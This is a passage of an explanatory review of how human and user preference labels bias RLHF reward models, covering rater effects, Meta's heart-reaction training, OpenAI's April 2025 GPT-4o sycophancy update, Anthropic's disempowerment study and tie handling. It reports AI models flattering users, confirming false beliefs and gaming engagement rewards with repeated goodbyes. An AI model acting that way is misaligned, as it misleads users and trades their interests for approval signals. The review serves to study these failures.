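The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, even though those answers contained the most. The cautious answers were probably more accurate partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers designed the experiment, so their own ratings may be biased, as they acknowledge.

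The instructions told crowdworkers to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. But crowdworkers were paid £0.60 per pair and earned a median of over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes. Their overall impression of an answer also seems to have affected how they judged its specific qualities. They were more likely to call an answer factually wrong when it belonged to a different prompt, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request.

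The percentages describe models from 2023, but recent work raises similar concerns. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) reviews psychological research in which immediate judgements relied on obvious cues such as fluency, while later ones could take consequences into account. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website for comparing chatbots, warns that style and the opening of an answer can influence votes too much.

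In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, people chose the longer answer 60.2% of the time and AI judges chose it 64.9% of the time. When they judged overall quality, this gap disappeared for answers of similar length and grew to 9.1 percentage points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. People's preference for longer answers isn't necessarily an error, because longer answers may be more complete.

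### Instructions, order and time

Instructions can change which features raters weigh. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, the overall scores from crowdworkers who also used a checklist to look for errors were more closely related to almost every kind of error than scores from people who had not seen the checklist. A developer who cares about accuracy might welcome this effect, but the labels would no longer show how users judge answers without a checklist.

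Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested such effects in a task where they knew what participants were supposed to value. People learned the scoring rules of a simple driving game and then chose between pairs of short routes. One group saw the points each route had earned, and another saw how far each route fell short of the best possible play. These measures can rank routes differently, for example when one route collects a coin but moves away from a much larger prize.

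Both groups' choices followed the displayed figure more closely than a control group's did, although nobody told the participants to use the figures. Training people to use one of the measures had a similar effect in the same game. Training in the harder measure, the shortfall from best play, did not carry over to a different game, perhaps because participants were tired. Changing only the wording of the question had less consistent effects. The experiments used routes on a grid rather than chatbot answers, so they show that the method of asking can change choices, but not how large the effect is in RLHF.

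Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite research in which people changed their judgements when they believed an AI system would learn from them. Some went against their own opinions to teach the system a norm.

The order of the answers has a small effect on which one people choose. Raters in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a study of an earlier dataset in NVIDIA's HelpSteer project, favoured the second answer by 5.1 percentage points. They may have remembered it better, or stronger models may have written more of the second answers. If the cause is memory, randomising the order almost removes the problem. A split of 52.5% to 47.5% is a shift of only 0.10 in log-odds, and if each answer appears second equally often, a true preference of 73% still appears as 73%.

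AI judges can be much more sensitive to the order of the answers. In *PRIMEAPE*, the AI judges kept the same verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons when the answers swapped places. In 15.0% of comparisons they chose whichever answer was shown first both times, and in 4.2% they chose whichever was shown second.

The evidence about time pressure is less direct. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which people judged whether someone had broken a rule. Those who had to wait 15 seconds relied more on the rule's literal wording than those who had to answer within 4 seconds. If raters respond similarly, hurrying them could change the standard they apply as well as the number of mistakes they make.

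A chatbot's speed may also affect the label. *compar:IA* suggests that voters may see fast answers as more fluent or reliable, but *Worth the Wait?* (2026) describes the opposite theory, that people take a delay as a sign of careful thought. A developer who compares models of different speeds could remove any such effect by generating both answers before showing either.

### Whether raters have a preference at all

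*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) raises the more basic objection that some labels do not reflect any preference, and argues that researchers should check whether labels reflect a preference before deciding how to combine them. It starts from a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question at different times. Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude.

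Ghafouri and colleagues place responses on a spectrum from non-attitudes, which carry no information about values, to genuine preferences. Constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind, fall in between. They carry partial information but may change with the context. A fourth category, measurement artifacts, covers responses caused by confusion or inattention.

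Four proposed diagnostics test whether a rater judges consistently: repeating an item later, rewording it, reversing the order of the answers, and comparing the rater's responses to different items about the same value. None of these would detect a difference between two raters who each apply their own understanding of "helpful" consistently, for example if one takes it to mean informative and the other emotionally supportive. Finding such differences requires interviews or statistical comparisons between groups.

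They applied some of these ideas to PRISM and to PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They counted a person's two ratings of similar material as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. This was true of 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms. The PRISM estimate is uncertain, since an appendix gives 55% for a much larger set of pairs. Also, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical answers, so in the other 71 people may have just liked one answer better.

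The researchers then examined the 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, answer and model were all the same.

| Category | Example from PRISM | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
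| Measurement artifact | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | A reply agreeing with a political opinion scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Use for training |

The analysis included only inconsistent ratings, so these counts do not measure how common each category is in PRISM. The classification also depended on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content.

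In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings for seven pairs of similar prompts. They considered three pairs equivalent, but 16.7% of ratings within those pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded version. In the other four pairs, one prompt seemed more harmful, but 7.9% of raters put the two in the wrong order by more than 15 points.

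The equivalent pairs also show why inconsistency and directional error are different problems. For two questions about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, but the changes mostly cancelled out, and the average scores were 48 and 49. For the two reactor prompts, a similar share (24%) changed their score by that much, but the averages were 80 and 65.

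### No preference or an unclear question

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the less consistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent raters also gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that less consistent raters tend to judge more permissively, so their inconsistency is not neutral noise.

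However, inconsistency here means the variance of a person's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, divided by the variance expected in random sets of that person's ratings. It does not measure whether people give the same prompt the same rating twice. Prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so a rater who distinguishes requests for help with self-harm from requests for instructions would look less consistent than one who condemns every prompt about it, even if both would repeat all their ratings a week later. The link with permissive judgements could therefore arise because stricter raters tend to give similar ratings to all prompts on a topic.

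The simulations in the appendix are another reason for caution. They repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and compared the majority verdicts with those from the full pool. Verdicts changed for 17 prompts when raters came only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. Some of the changes may therefore come from halving the pool, whichever half is kept.

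In the statistical model for PluriHarms, differences between themes accounted for about half of the variance in inconsistency, and differences between raters accounted for about a tenth. Raters' demographic and psychological traits predicted very little of the variance. The differences between themes fit the idea that some questions are harder or less clear than others, although some themes may also contain a wider range of prompts.

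A rater may have a preference even if they score an identical item differently the second time. The person who scored the reply about Kanye West 87 and 54 might firmly value both balance and directness, but have thought about balance the first time and directness the second. PRISM also showed up to four opening answers together, so the reply to "Hello" might have looked good beside some alternatives and poor beside others.

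A better test would be to ask raters separately whether the reply was balanced and whether it answered the question, then repeat both questions later. Stable answers would suggest that the original question was unclear, while unstable ones would make a non-attitude more likely. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking about such dimensions separately and repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that a basic check like this would add 5–10% to the cost of labelling, but say it is unknown whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency would improve a reward model.

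A rater's lack of preference, or non-attitude, does not necessarily harm a reward model. If raters who do not care between two greetings choose at random, the model will correctly learn that neither is preferred. But they may instead choose the longer or more confident answer just to finish the task, which would teach the model a preference they do not have.

### Raters under strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that distressing or stressful working conditions could also bias labels in one direction. They suggest that raters under sustained strain may prefer answers that validate a user's feelings immediately and offer practical help later. No direct evidence supports this hypothesis. Studies and news reports have documented psychological strain among content moderators and people who label harmful material, but little is known about raters who compare chatbot answers.

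In one example, strain moves a preference from 0.50 to 0.53, which adds about 0.12 to the reward gap. Later training can amplify even a gap this small.

Neither agreement between raters nor held-out labels from the same raters would reveal the problem. Two independent raters who each choose an answer with probability p agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 50.0% when p is 0.50 and 50.2% when p is 0.53, so the shared error slightly increases agreement. This is a practical concern. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowdworkers' agreement about factual errors was 0.64 in the first experiment, on a scale where 1 is perfect, yet in the second they reported far fewer errors than the researchers found.

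Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than its size suggests. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation between raters in the same group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The 0.1 is an assumption, since nobody has measured this correlation for preference data. Such a correlation would make the estimated preference less precise but would not change the size of the average shift.

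Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit to look for signs of the effect in finished models. It would use 200 prompts, divided equally between trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and requests on the border between emotional support and safety refusals. A model would write at least five answers to each prompt, and software would measure features such as how early the answers validate the user's feelings and how often they redirect the user to other help. If the hypothesis is right, the answers will validate feelings early and strongly on distressing topics but not on neutral ones.

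The first step is a pilot that would test whether the measurements are reliable, using three successive versions of Tulu 3 8B, an open model. The pilot could hardly show whether strained raters caused any pattern, because GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for the model's training. A direct test would need records of raters' working conditions and their choices over time, or an experiment that randomly assigned raters to different conditions. Such an experiment would need ethical review, because exposing people to distressing material could harm them.

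## Ratings that users volunteer

Paid raters judge every comparison they receive. Chatbot users can press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, add an emoji to an answer or copy its text, but they usually do none of these. Whether they respond depends on the answer, the task and how satisfied they are. Volunteered ratings are therefore the clearest case of preference data in which some opinions are more likely to be recorded than others, but they do come from the people a chatbot is supposed to serve.

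### Who responds

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined a coding assistant that Google's programmers use at work. Over nine weeks, a random sample of 372 regular users sent it about 36,000 messages but rated only about 200 of its answers, or 0.6%. Nam and colleagues think programmers have too little motivation to interrupt their work to rate answers.

They then used a language model to look for signs of satisfaction or annoyance in the messages themselves. About 7% of messages were negative in tone and 1% were positive, probably partly because complaining is more likely than thanking to get the programmer a better answer. Conversations with a negative tone lasted about 10 turns, compared with about 4 for neutral ones, so a random sample of messages will overrepresent conversations that went badly. A third of all conversations consisted of a single message and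 so contained no reaction to analyse.

Complaints can dominate button presses too. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a commercial system in which 34% of ratings were positive, although an estimated 83% of interactions were satisfactory. By the selection-ratio formula, dissatisfied users must have been between nine and ten times as likely to rate as satisfied ones. The 83% is uncertain because it comes from an earlier filing on Morandi and Viswanathan's own correction method. They also report that some kinds of interaction were over 28 times as likely as others to attract feedback.

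Copying depends on the task even more directly. People copy code and email drafts because they need the text elsewhere, while someone who asks whether a mole looks dangerous only reads the answer. A reward model trained on copying might learn to favour text that is ready to paste.

The selection ratio probably differs between answers, because a programmer with a broken build and a lonely person saying goodnight to a chatbot have different reasons to respond and like different kinds of answer. If the tendency to complain were the same for every answer, it would not distort the differences between them.

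### Love reactions as a training signal

Meta has published an unusually detailed account of training on such signals, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used "Love" reactions from Meta AI, the company's general chatbot, which users leave by holding a finger on an answer and selecting a heart. About 0.1% of answers received one. The reactions clustered in recommendations, personal writing and conversations in which people bonded with the AI, and users often left them to end a conversation on a friendly note.

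Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention, defined as new users still being active 8 to 14 days after their first day. When the share of answers a person gave a heart on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher. The same difference was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. The analysis controlled for the number of prompts and image requests each person made that day. However, 10 percentage points is a hundred times the average rate of hearts, and people who send hearts to a chatbot may be more likely to return regardless of its answers.

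The training set had one million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, an answer, and a label of 1 if the answer received a heart and 0 if it did not. At the natural rate, only about 1,000 answers would have had hearts, so Han and colleagues raised the number to 100,000, or 10%. If they sampled at random within each group, this multiplied every answer's odds of a heart by about 111, which adds 4.7 to each log-odds and leaves the differences in log-odds between answers unchanged.

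The meaning of a 0 is a more serious problem. It covers users who disliked the answer, users who did not care, and users who liked it but did not bother to react. If only people who like an answer give it a heart,

P(heart) = P(user likes the answer) × P(user reacts, given that they like it).

In an invented example, 80% of users like a correct answer about train times, and 0.05% of those users leave a heart. Only 60% like a warm goodbye, but 0.3% of those users leave a heart. Overall, 0.04% of users leave a heart for the train times and 0.18% for the goodbye, so a model that predicts hearts perfectly will score the goodbye 4.5 times as high, even though fewer users like it.

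### Predicting reactions and measuring quality

The reward model, P[Love], predicted hearts well. On 5,000 later conversations, it scored answers with a heart above answers without one 85% of the time (an AUC of 0.85). Some of this success could come from recognising the kind of conversation, since hearts are more common in some kinds than others.

A second test avoids that problem. Han and colleagues collected answers to the same 10,000 prompts from ten versions of the chatbot, and compared each version's average score with the change in its rate of hearts when real users tried it. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the lower end is a high correlation. Before releasing a new version, developers could use such a model to predict whether it will attract more hearts.

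Both tests check the predictions against more hearts, so neither shows that hearts measure quality. If one version of a chatbot says goodbye more warmly and another gives better travel advice, P[Love] could correctly predict that the first will receive more hearts, even though users might be better off with the second. A developer would need an independent check, such as whether the answers were true or whether users still approved of them a month later. Mortality was such a check for thyroid cancer in South Korea.

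Han and colleagues found that P[Love] distinguished poorly between factual and false answers, and considered it useful mainly for tone and style. They do not claim to measure satisfaction directly, and they recommend using P[Love] with separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety.

P[Love] also sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses their request. Han and colleagues tried using a small safety classifier to filter out the data responsible, but it made little difference. They kept those examples and relied on a separate safety reward during training.

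They also tested whether ratings of single answers are worse training data than comparisons. They took the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, kept one answer at random from each pair, and labelled it 1 if the rater had chosen it and 0 otherwise. A reward model trained on these labels was 3% less accurate at choosing between two answers than one trained on the original pairs, so the format itself seems to reduce accuracy only slightly.

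However, this experiment leaves out most of what makes volunteered ratings difficult. A paid rater had judged every pair, so no missing rating was counted as a 0. Keeping a random answer from each pair also gave every kind of prompt about as many 1s as 0s, so the kind of prompt alone could not help the model predict the rating.

### What training on reactions changed

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. All three used a helpfulness reward with a weight of 0.7 and a safety reward with a weight of 0.3, both based on the judgements of paid annotators. The versions differed only in how much additional weight they gave to P[Love]. The researchers compared them in an A/B test, randomly assigning users to the versions and collecting at least a million prompts for each.

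| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million answers | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unnecessary refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

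Random assignment makes it very likely that the training caused the 28% increase. The 9.7% increase is less certain, with an interval from about 0.7% to 19%. That interval may be too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent even when they come from the same user.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%, but percentages of a reward score mean little because its zero point is arbitrary. Differences between scores are easier to interpret. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure is about 52%. The loss per answer is modest but affects every user, while the 28% increase in hearts amounts to 280 more per million answers.

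The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Average length hardly changed, because Han and colleagues had kept the correlation between P[Love] and length low (0.10). Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, the same kinds of conversation in which users had given them before.

Both versions trained on P[Love] also tended to end conversations. They asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and used more phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" In the training data, answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, probably because people who are about to leave use the heart to say goodbye. The policy could say goodbye without having pleased the user. In one conversation, the aggressive version answered each of a series of unintelligible messages with a goodbye.

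Han and colleagues suggest, but did not test, rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness, which might allow a goodbye where the user expects one. They preferred the moderate version, in which they saw no repeated goodbyes, although it used "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline.

### User signals in Meta's character chatbots

A second group at Meta, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), reached a more cautious conclusion. *CharacterFlywheel* describes 15 versions of a model meant to increase engagement on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, where users can create fictional characters and chat with them. The group measured engagement by "breadth", the average share of periods in which users were active, and "depth", the amount of activity among users who were active at all. Seven of the eight versions tested after the public launch in July 2024 improved on both.

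Nie and colleagues trained models to predict five user signals: a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a written comment, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, the models that predicted continuing and thumbs-up ranked chatbot versions much like a reward model trained on paid annotators' comparisons. But the researchers judged their models unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning because of four biases.

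Feedback can be delayed because users seldom press thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question, but may do so when it later gives a concrete answer. The rating is counted toward only the last message, so the reward model learns to score long answers above clarifying questions, even if the question made the good answer possible.

Ratings also cluster at the end of a conversation, when people and chatbots exchange thanks and good wishes. The reward model can then learn to associate ratings with these pleasantries instead of with what prompted the ratings. Nie and colleagues link this pattern to flattery, and it also produced the goodbyes in the study by Han and colleagues.

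The ratio of positive to negative ratings varies between tasks such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model can predict ratings from the task rather than the quality of the answer. Similarly, a user who was already pleased is more likely to press thumbs-up, and the models gave too much weight to signs of satisfaction in previous messages.

The task and the earlier mood are the same for every candidate answer to a given prompt, so a score based only on them would make no difference when an optimiser compares those answers. Relying on them may still do harm if a model has learned little else, or if an answer can change what the task appears to be, for example by turning a neutral conversation into a flirtatious one. Nie and colleagues describe the four biases from experience and do not report how large they are.

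Nie and colleagues also cite the failure of their twelfth version, V12, which raised breadth by only 0.05% and lowered depth by 2.9%. Before the release, a reward model based on users' conversations had scored V12's answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%. A reward model based on internal test conversations scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. They concluded that training had exploited errors in the first reward model, which had fitted one set of conversations too closely. They now treat a large gap between the two models as a warning and try to keep the win rate below 65%.

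V12 is weaker evidence against thumbs and hearts than it might seem, because Nie and colleagues' main signal came from a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons. The failure therefore shows the danger of optimising too hard against any kind of reward model. V12 also used far more emojis than most versions, which the group corrected by changing its instructions to annotators and its mix of data.

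Some changes in style have causes other than the reward model. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from answers before scoring, so the reward model could not favour them. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers attribute this rise to the policy copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

The group still used its predictions of whether users would continue or give a thumbs-up as additional scores when choosing the best of several generated answers for fine-tuning. This gives user signals some influence, but the policy cannot keep adjusting its writing to raise those scores, as it can in reinforcement learning.

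### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more public failure with an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT. It began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

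OpenAI first explained GPT‑4o's sycophancy, its tendency to tell people what they want to hear, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" without considering how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, and it promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that thumbs ratings were only one part of an update that combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The change to user feedback added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT.

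OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect. The company called this an early assessment. It did not report training a version without the thumbs reward, so the size of that reward's contribution is unknown.

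A different additional reward might also have caused some of the damage, because any new signal weakens the influence of the existing ones. Han and colleagues found that helpfulness fell when they gave hearts more weight. The shift towards flattery is harder to explain by this weakening alone, since a reward for correct arithmetic, for example, would not obviously encourage flattery.

OpenAI's tests also failed to stop the release. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

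Those signals included thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If a bias in thumbs ratings had helped to cause the problem, the resulting model would tend to score well on a test that counted those ratings. The testers' unease was the closest thing to an independent measure, and OpenAI decided to give such judgements more weight in future releases.

### Approval of conversations that may mislead users

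Anthropic has looked for a similar leaning in ratings of its own chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) defines "disempowerment potential" as the risk that a conversation will distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or lead the user to act against their own values. Examples include the chatbot confirming a user's belief that strangers are persecuting them, declaring a user's partner "toxic" and writing every message a user sends in a romance. In a general sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common severe form of disempowerment potential appeared in fewer than one in a thousand.

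Sharma and colleagues studied over 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They used an automated classifier to identify those with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of harm. All three groups had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the whole set, and this pattern was consistent across subjects.

The results differed when the conversation contained signs that harm had occurred. Approval was still above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted on the chatbot's advice or adopted its moral judgements in ways that did not reflect their own values. Sharma and colleagues explain that the signs of those last two harms often include expressions of regret, while people with a false belief may not know that they have one. Users can therefore give a thumbs-up to responses containing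 errors that they are unlikely to notice.

These comparisons do not show that users would have preferred the harmful answer to a better one. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody rated an alternative answer to the same messages. People who ask a chatbot to confirm their suspicions may be easier to please than people who ask it to repair a program, and what they want affects both the answer and the rating. Users who had disempowering conversations may also be more or less likely than others to press thumbs-up when satisfied. Sharma and colleagues make the more cautious argument that users would be expected to give lower ratings if they noticed and disliked this kind of behaviour.

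In the same data, the share of rated interactions with disempowerment potential rose over the year, especially from about June 2025. Users may have become more trusting, or new models may have behaved differently. The mix of rated conversations may also have changed. If better models make fewer basic mistakes, people will send fewer complaints about those mistakes, and conversations about relationships or health will make up more of the ratings even if they have not become more common. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations, but they found an increase within the high-risk subjects, so a change in the mix of subjects cannot account for all of the rise.

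They also tested whether a preference model would encourage such answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, and a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness chose among them. Giving it more answers to choose from did not substantially change the share of disempowering ones selected. The preference model thus showed no strong leaning toward disempowering answers of the kind that the thumbs ratings suggest, but it also did little to screen them out. The classifier that identified disempowering answers was inconsistent, which could have hidden a small effect.

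### Feedback inside conversations

Users also reveal their opinions in what they write next, for example by correcting an error or repeating a request. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied such remarks in two public collections of conversations. WildChat came from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M came from the Chatbot Arena website, where many visitors were testing the models.

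In 34 randomly chosen WildChat conversations, Liu and colleagues found feedback in 30 of the 34 users' second messages and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. This is far more than the 0.6% of answers that Google's programmers rated, but Liu and colleagues defined feedback much more broadly, counting rephrased requests and requests for missing information as negative feedback. Praise was rare. Users who got what they needed and left after one answer gave no feedback, so these records still over-represent people whose first answer was not enough.

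For a larger analysis, Liu and colleagues used a language model to find the feedback. On conversations they had labelled by hand, the model found only 36% of the feedback, and 61% of what it marked was feedback. An automatic detector therefore further filters which judgements enter the data.

Praise meant different things in the two collections. In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise were better written and more demanding than average, which suggests that people were pleased with good answers to hard questions. In LMSYS, the prompts that led to praise were worse than average. Many came from users who were trying to get a model to break its rules and praised it for complying so that it would continue. In both collections, prompts that led to praise were also slightly more toxic than randomly selected ones. A developer who rewarded praised answers without checking their content would therefore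 reward some harmful ones.

The researchers found little sign that refusals caused the complaints. Fewer than 3% of answers were refusals, and the share did not differ meaningfully among answers that drew praise, complaints or neither.

Training on this feedback had mixed results. Liu and colleagues first tried a method that encourages praised answers and discourages criticised ones. With LMSYS data, this method left the open model Vicuna-7B at 6.09 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short conversations. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, it lowered the model's score from 26.0 to 21.3.

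They then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each criticised answer, using either the request and the complaint or the request alone, and trained Vicuna-7B on the new answers. With WildChat data, adding the complaint raised Vicuna-7B's MT-Bench score from 6.38 to 6.86 but lowered its WildBench score from 28.0 to 23.4. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to infer unstated wishes may follow detailed instructions less closely.

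Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the evaluation is at fault. They started with 500 good answers and had a large language model write four flawed versions of every one, each with a different kind of error, such as swapping cause and effect. The model also wrote the kind of feedback a user might give. They then had this model and a small one try to repair the 2,000 flawed answers, with and without the feedback. The large model fixed 96% of the errors with feedback and 86% without it. The small model fixed 78% with feedback and 43% without it.

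Across 1,000 real pieces of feedback, the large model solved 89% of the problems when it saw the feedback and 70% when it did not. The small model solved 53% with the feedback and 26% without it. When only the answer written with feedback solved the problem, an AI judge preferred that answer in 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. Judges that miss such improvements would make user feedback look less useful than it is.

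The experiment with inserted errors is more convincing than the one with real feedback. In the real conversations, "solving the problem" meant doing what the user had asked, which favours a model that has been given the request. Human checkers also agreed only weakly with the automatic assessment of those cases (0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.81 for the inserted errors.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had to discard about half of the real feedback because each piece applied only to the user who gave it. For example, a user might ask for a pasta recipe and then say it should be vegan. A reward model trained on such feedback could learn to prefer vegan recipes for everyone, when the better lesson might be to ask about dietary requirements.

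### The case for user feedback

Users know what they wanted, which is the best reason to use their feedback. A paid rater can check whether an explanation of a build error looks sensible, but the programmer who asked for it finds out whether the program runs. Han and colleagues argue that expert annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share the priorities of the people who use its products. Users also bring new tasks as soon as they have them, while a list of prompts for annotators may be months old.

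Feedback also has some connection to later behaviour. Besides Meta's results for hearts and thumbs, Nam and colleagues found that programmers whose messages were more positive in one month were slightly more likely to use the assistant in the next. The correlation was 0.15, which accounts for only about 2% of the variation. Returning to a chatbot also doesn't prove that it helped, since people may depend on it or have no other option from their employer.

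A thumbs-down is often informative even when the overall approval rate is not. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a developer can read the conversation to find out what. Complaints are over-represented, but this matters little for that purpose as long as nobody treats their number as the failure rate.

Recording behavior from everyone in a study, instead of relying on volunteered ratings, could avoid the selection that occurs when users decide whether to respond. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference (2026)* uses mouse movements and gaze to predict which of two answers a person prefers, and finds both more useful than the answers' length. However, people who agree to have their gaze recorded may not be typical users, and people can pay attention to an answer because it confuses them as well as because they like it.

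Developers can also use users' prompts without relying on their ratings. In one test by Nie and colleagues, training on prompts from recent conversations with the latest model raised the depth of engagement by 10.6% and its breadth by 1.6%, compared with training on prompts from conversations with older versions. Paid annotators can compare answers to any of these prompts, so the data also includes requests from the majority of users, who don't leave ratings.

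## What is discarded before training

Developers seldom train on every comparison they collect. They commonly remove ties, weak preferences, items on which raters disagree, and the work of raters who fail quality checks, because these labels seem to contain more noise than information. But raters' indifference or disagreement about a pair of answers is also evidence of how much the difference between the answers matters, and a reward model trained without such pairs can overestimate that difference.

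### Ties

The standard Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for a tie, so the simplest treatment is to drop ties. In a hypothetical example, raters judge 100 pairs of answers that differ in length but not in quality, and 100 pairs that differ in accuracy.

| | Pairs that differ in length | Pairs that differ in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 70 | 10 |
| Wins for the longer or more accurate answer | 18 | 54 |
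| Wins for the other answer | 12 | 36 |
| Win rate without ties | 60% | 60% |
| Fitted reward gap without ties | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Win rate with each tie as half a win | 53% | 59% |
| Fitted reward gap with ties | 0.12 | 0.36 |

When the developer drops the ties, length appears to be worth as much as accuracy, although it is worth only a third as much in the full data. The developer could not detect this from the remaining data, because dropping ties leaves the ratio of wins to losses unchanged.

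The convention of counting a tie as half a win can mislead. Some raters call a tie because the answers are equally good, and others because looking for an error would take too long. Ties of the second kind lower the reward for accuracy.

Another option is to add ties to the model as a third outcome. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, does this with a parameter k that sets how readily people call ties. The paper uses k = 5, which in the usual form of such a model means that two equally good videos tie two thirds of the time. It reports that the standard model often gives tied pairs a sizeable reward gap, while the version with ties pulls those gaps towards zero.

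How ties are handled does not always matter. *RENEW* (2026) trained models to predict what happens next in puzzles such as mazes, and found small, inconsistent differences between dropping ties and labelling them 0.5. But a program supplied the labels, and it recorded a tie only when two predictions had exactly the same error. The program had no bias toward length or similar features that the ties could have offset.

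### Training on ties

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, ICML 2026) explains how a model comes to rely on irrelevant features and how ties can reduce that reliance. It studies Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In the simple case its theory covers, DPO is a logistic regression on the differences between chosen and rejected answers. The same mathematics applies to a Bradley–Terry reward model that adds up weighted features.

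Take one relevant feature, accuracy, and one irrelevant feature, length. Let μA and μL be the average amounts by which chosen answers exceed rejected ones in accuracy and length, VA and VL the averages of the squared differences, and C the average product of the two differences. As long as the differences in score are small, training gives length the weight

(2/β) × (VA μL − C μA) / (VA VL − C²),

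where β is a setting of DPO that equals 1 for an ordinary reward model.

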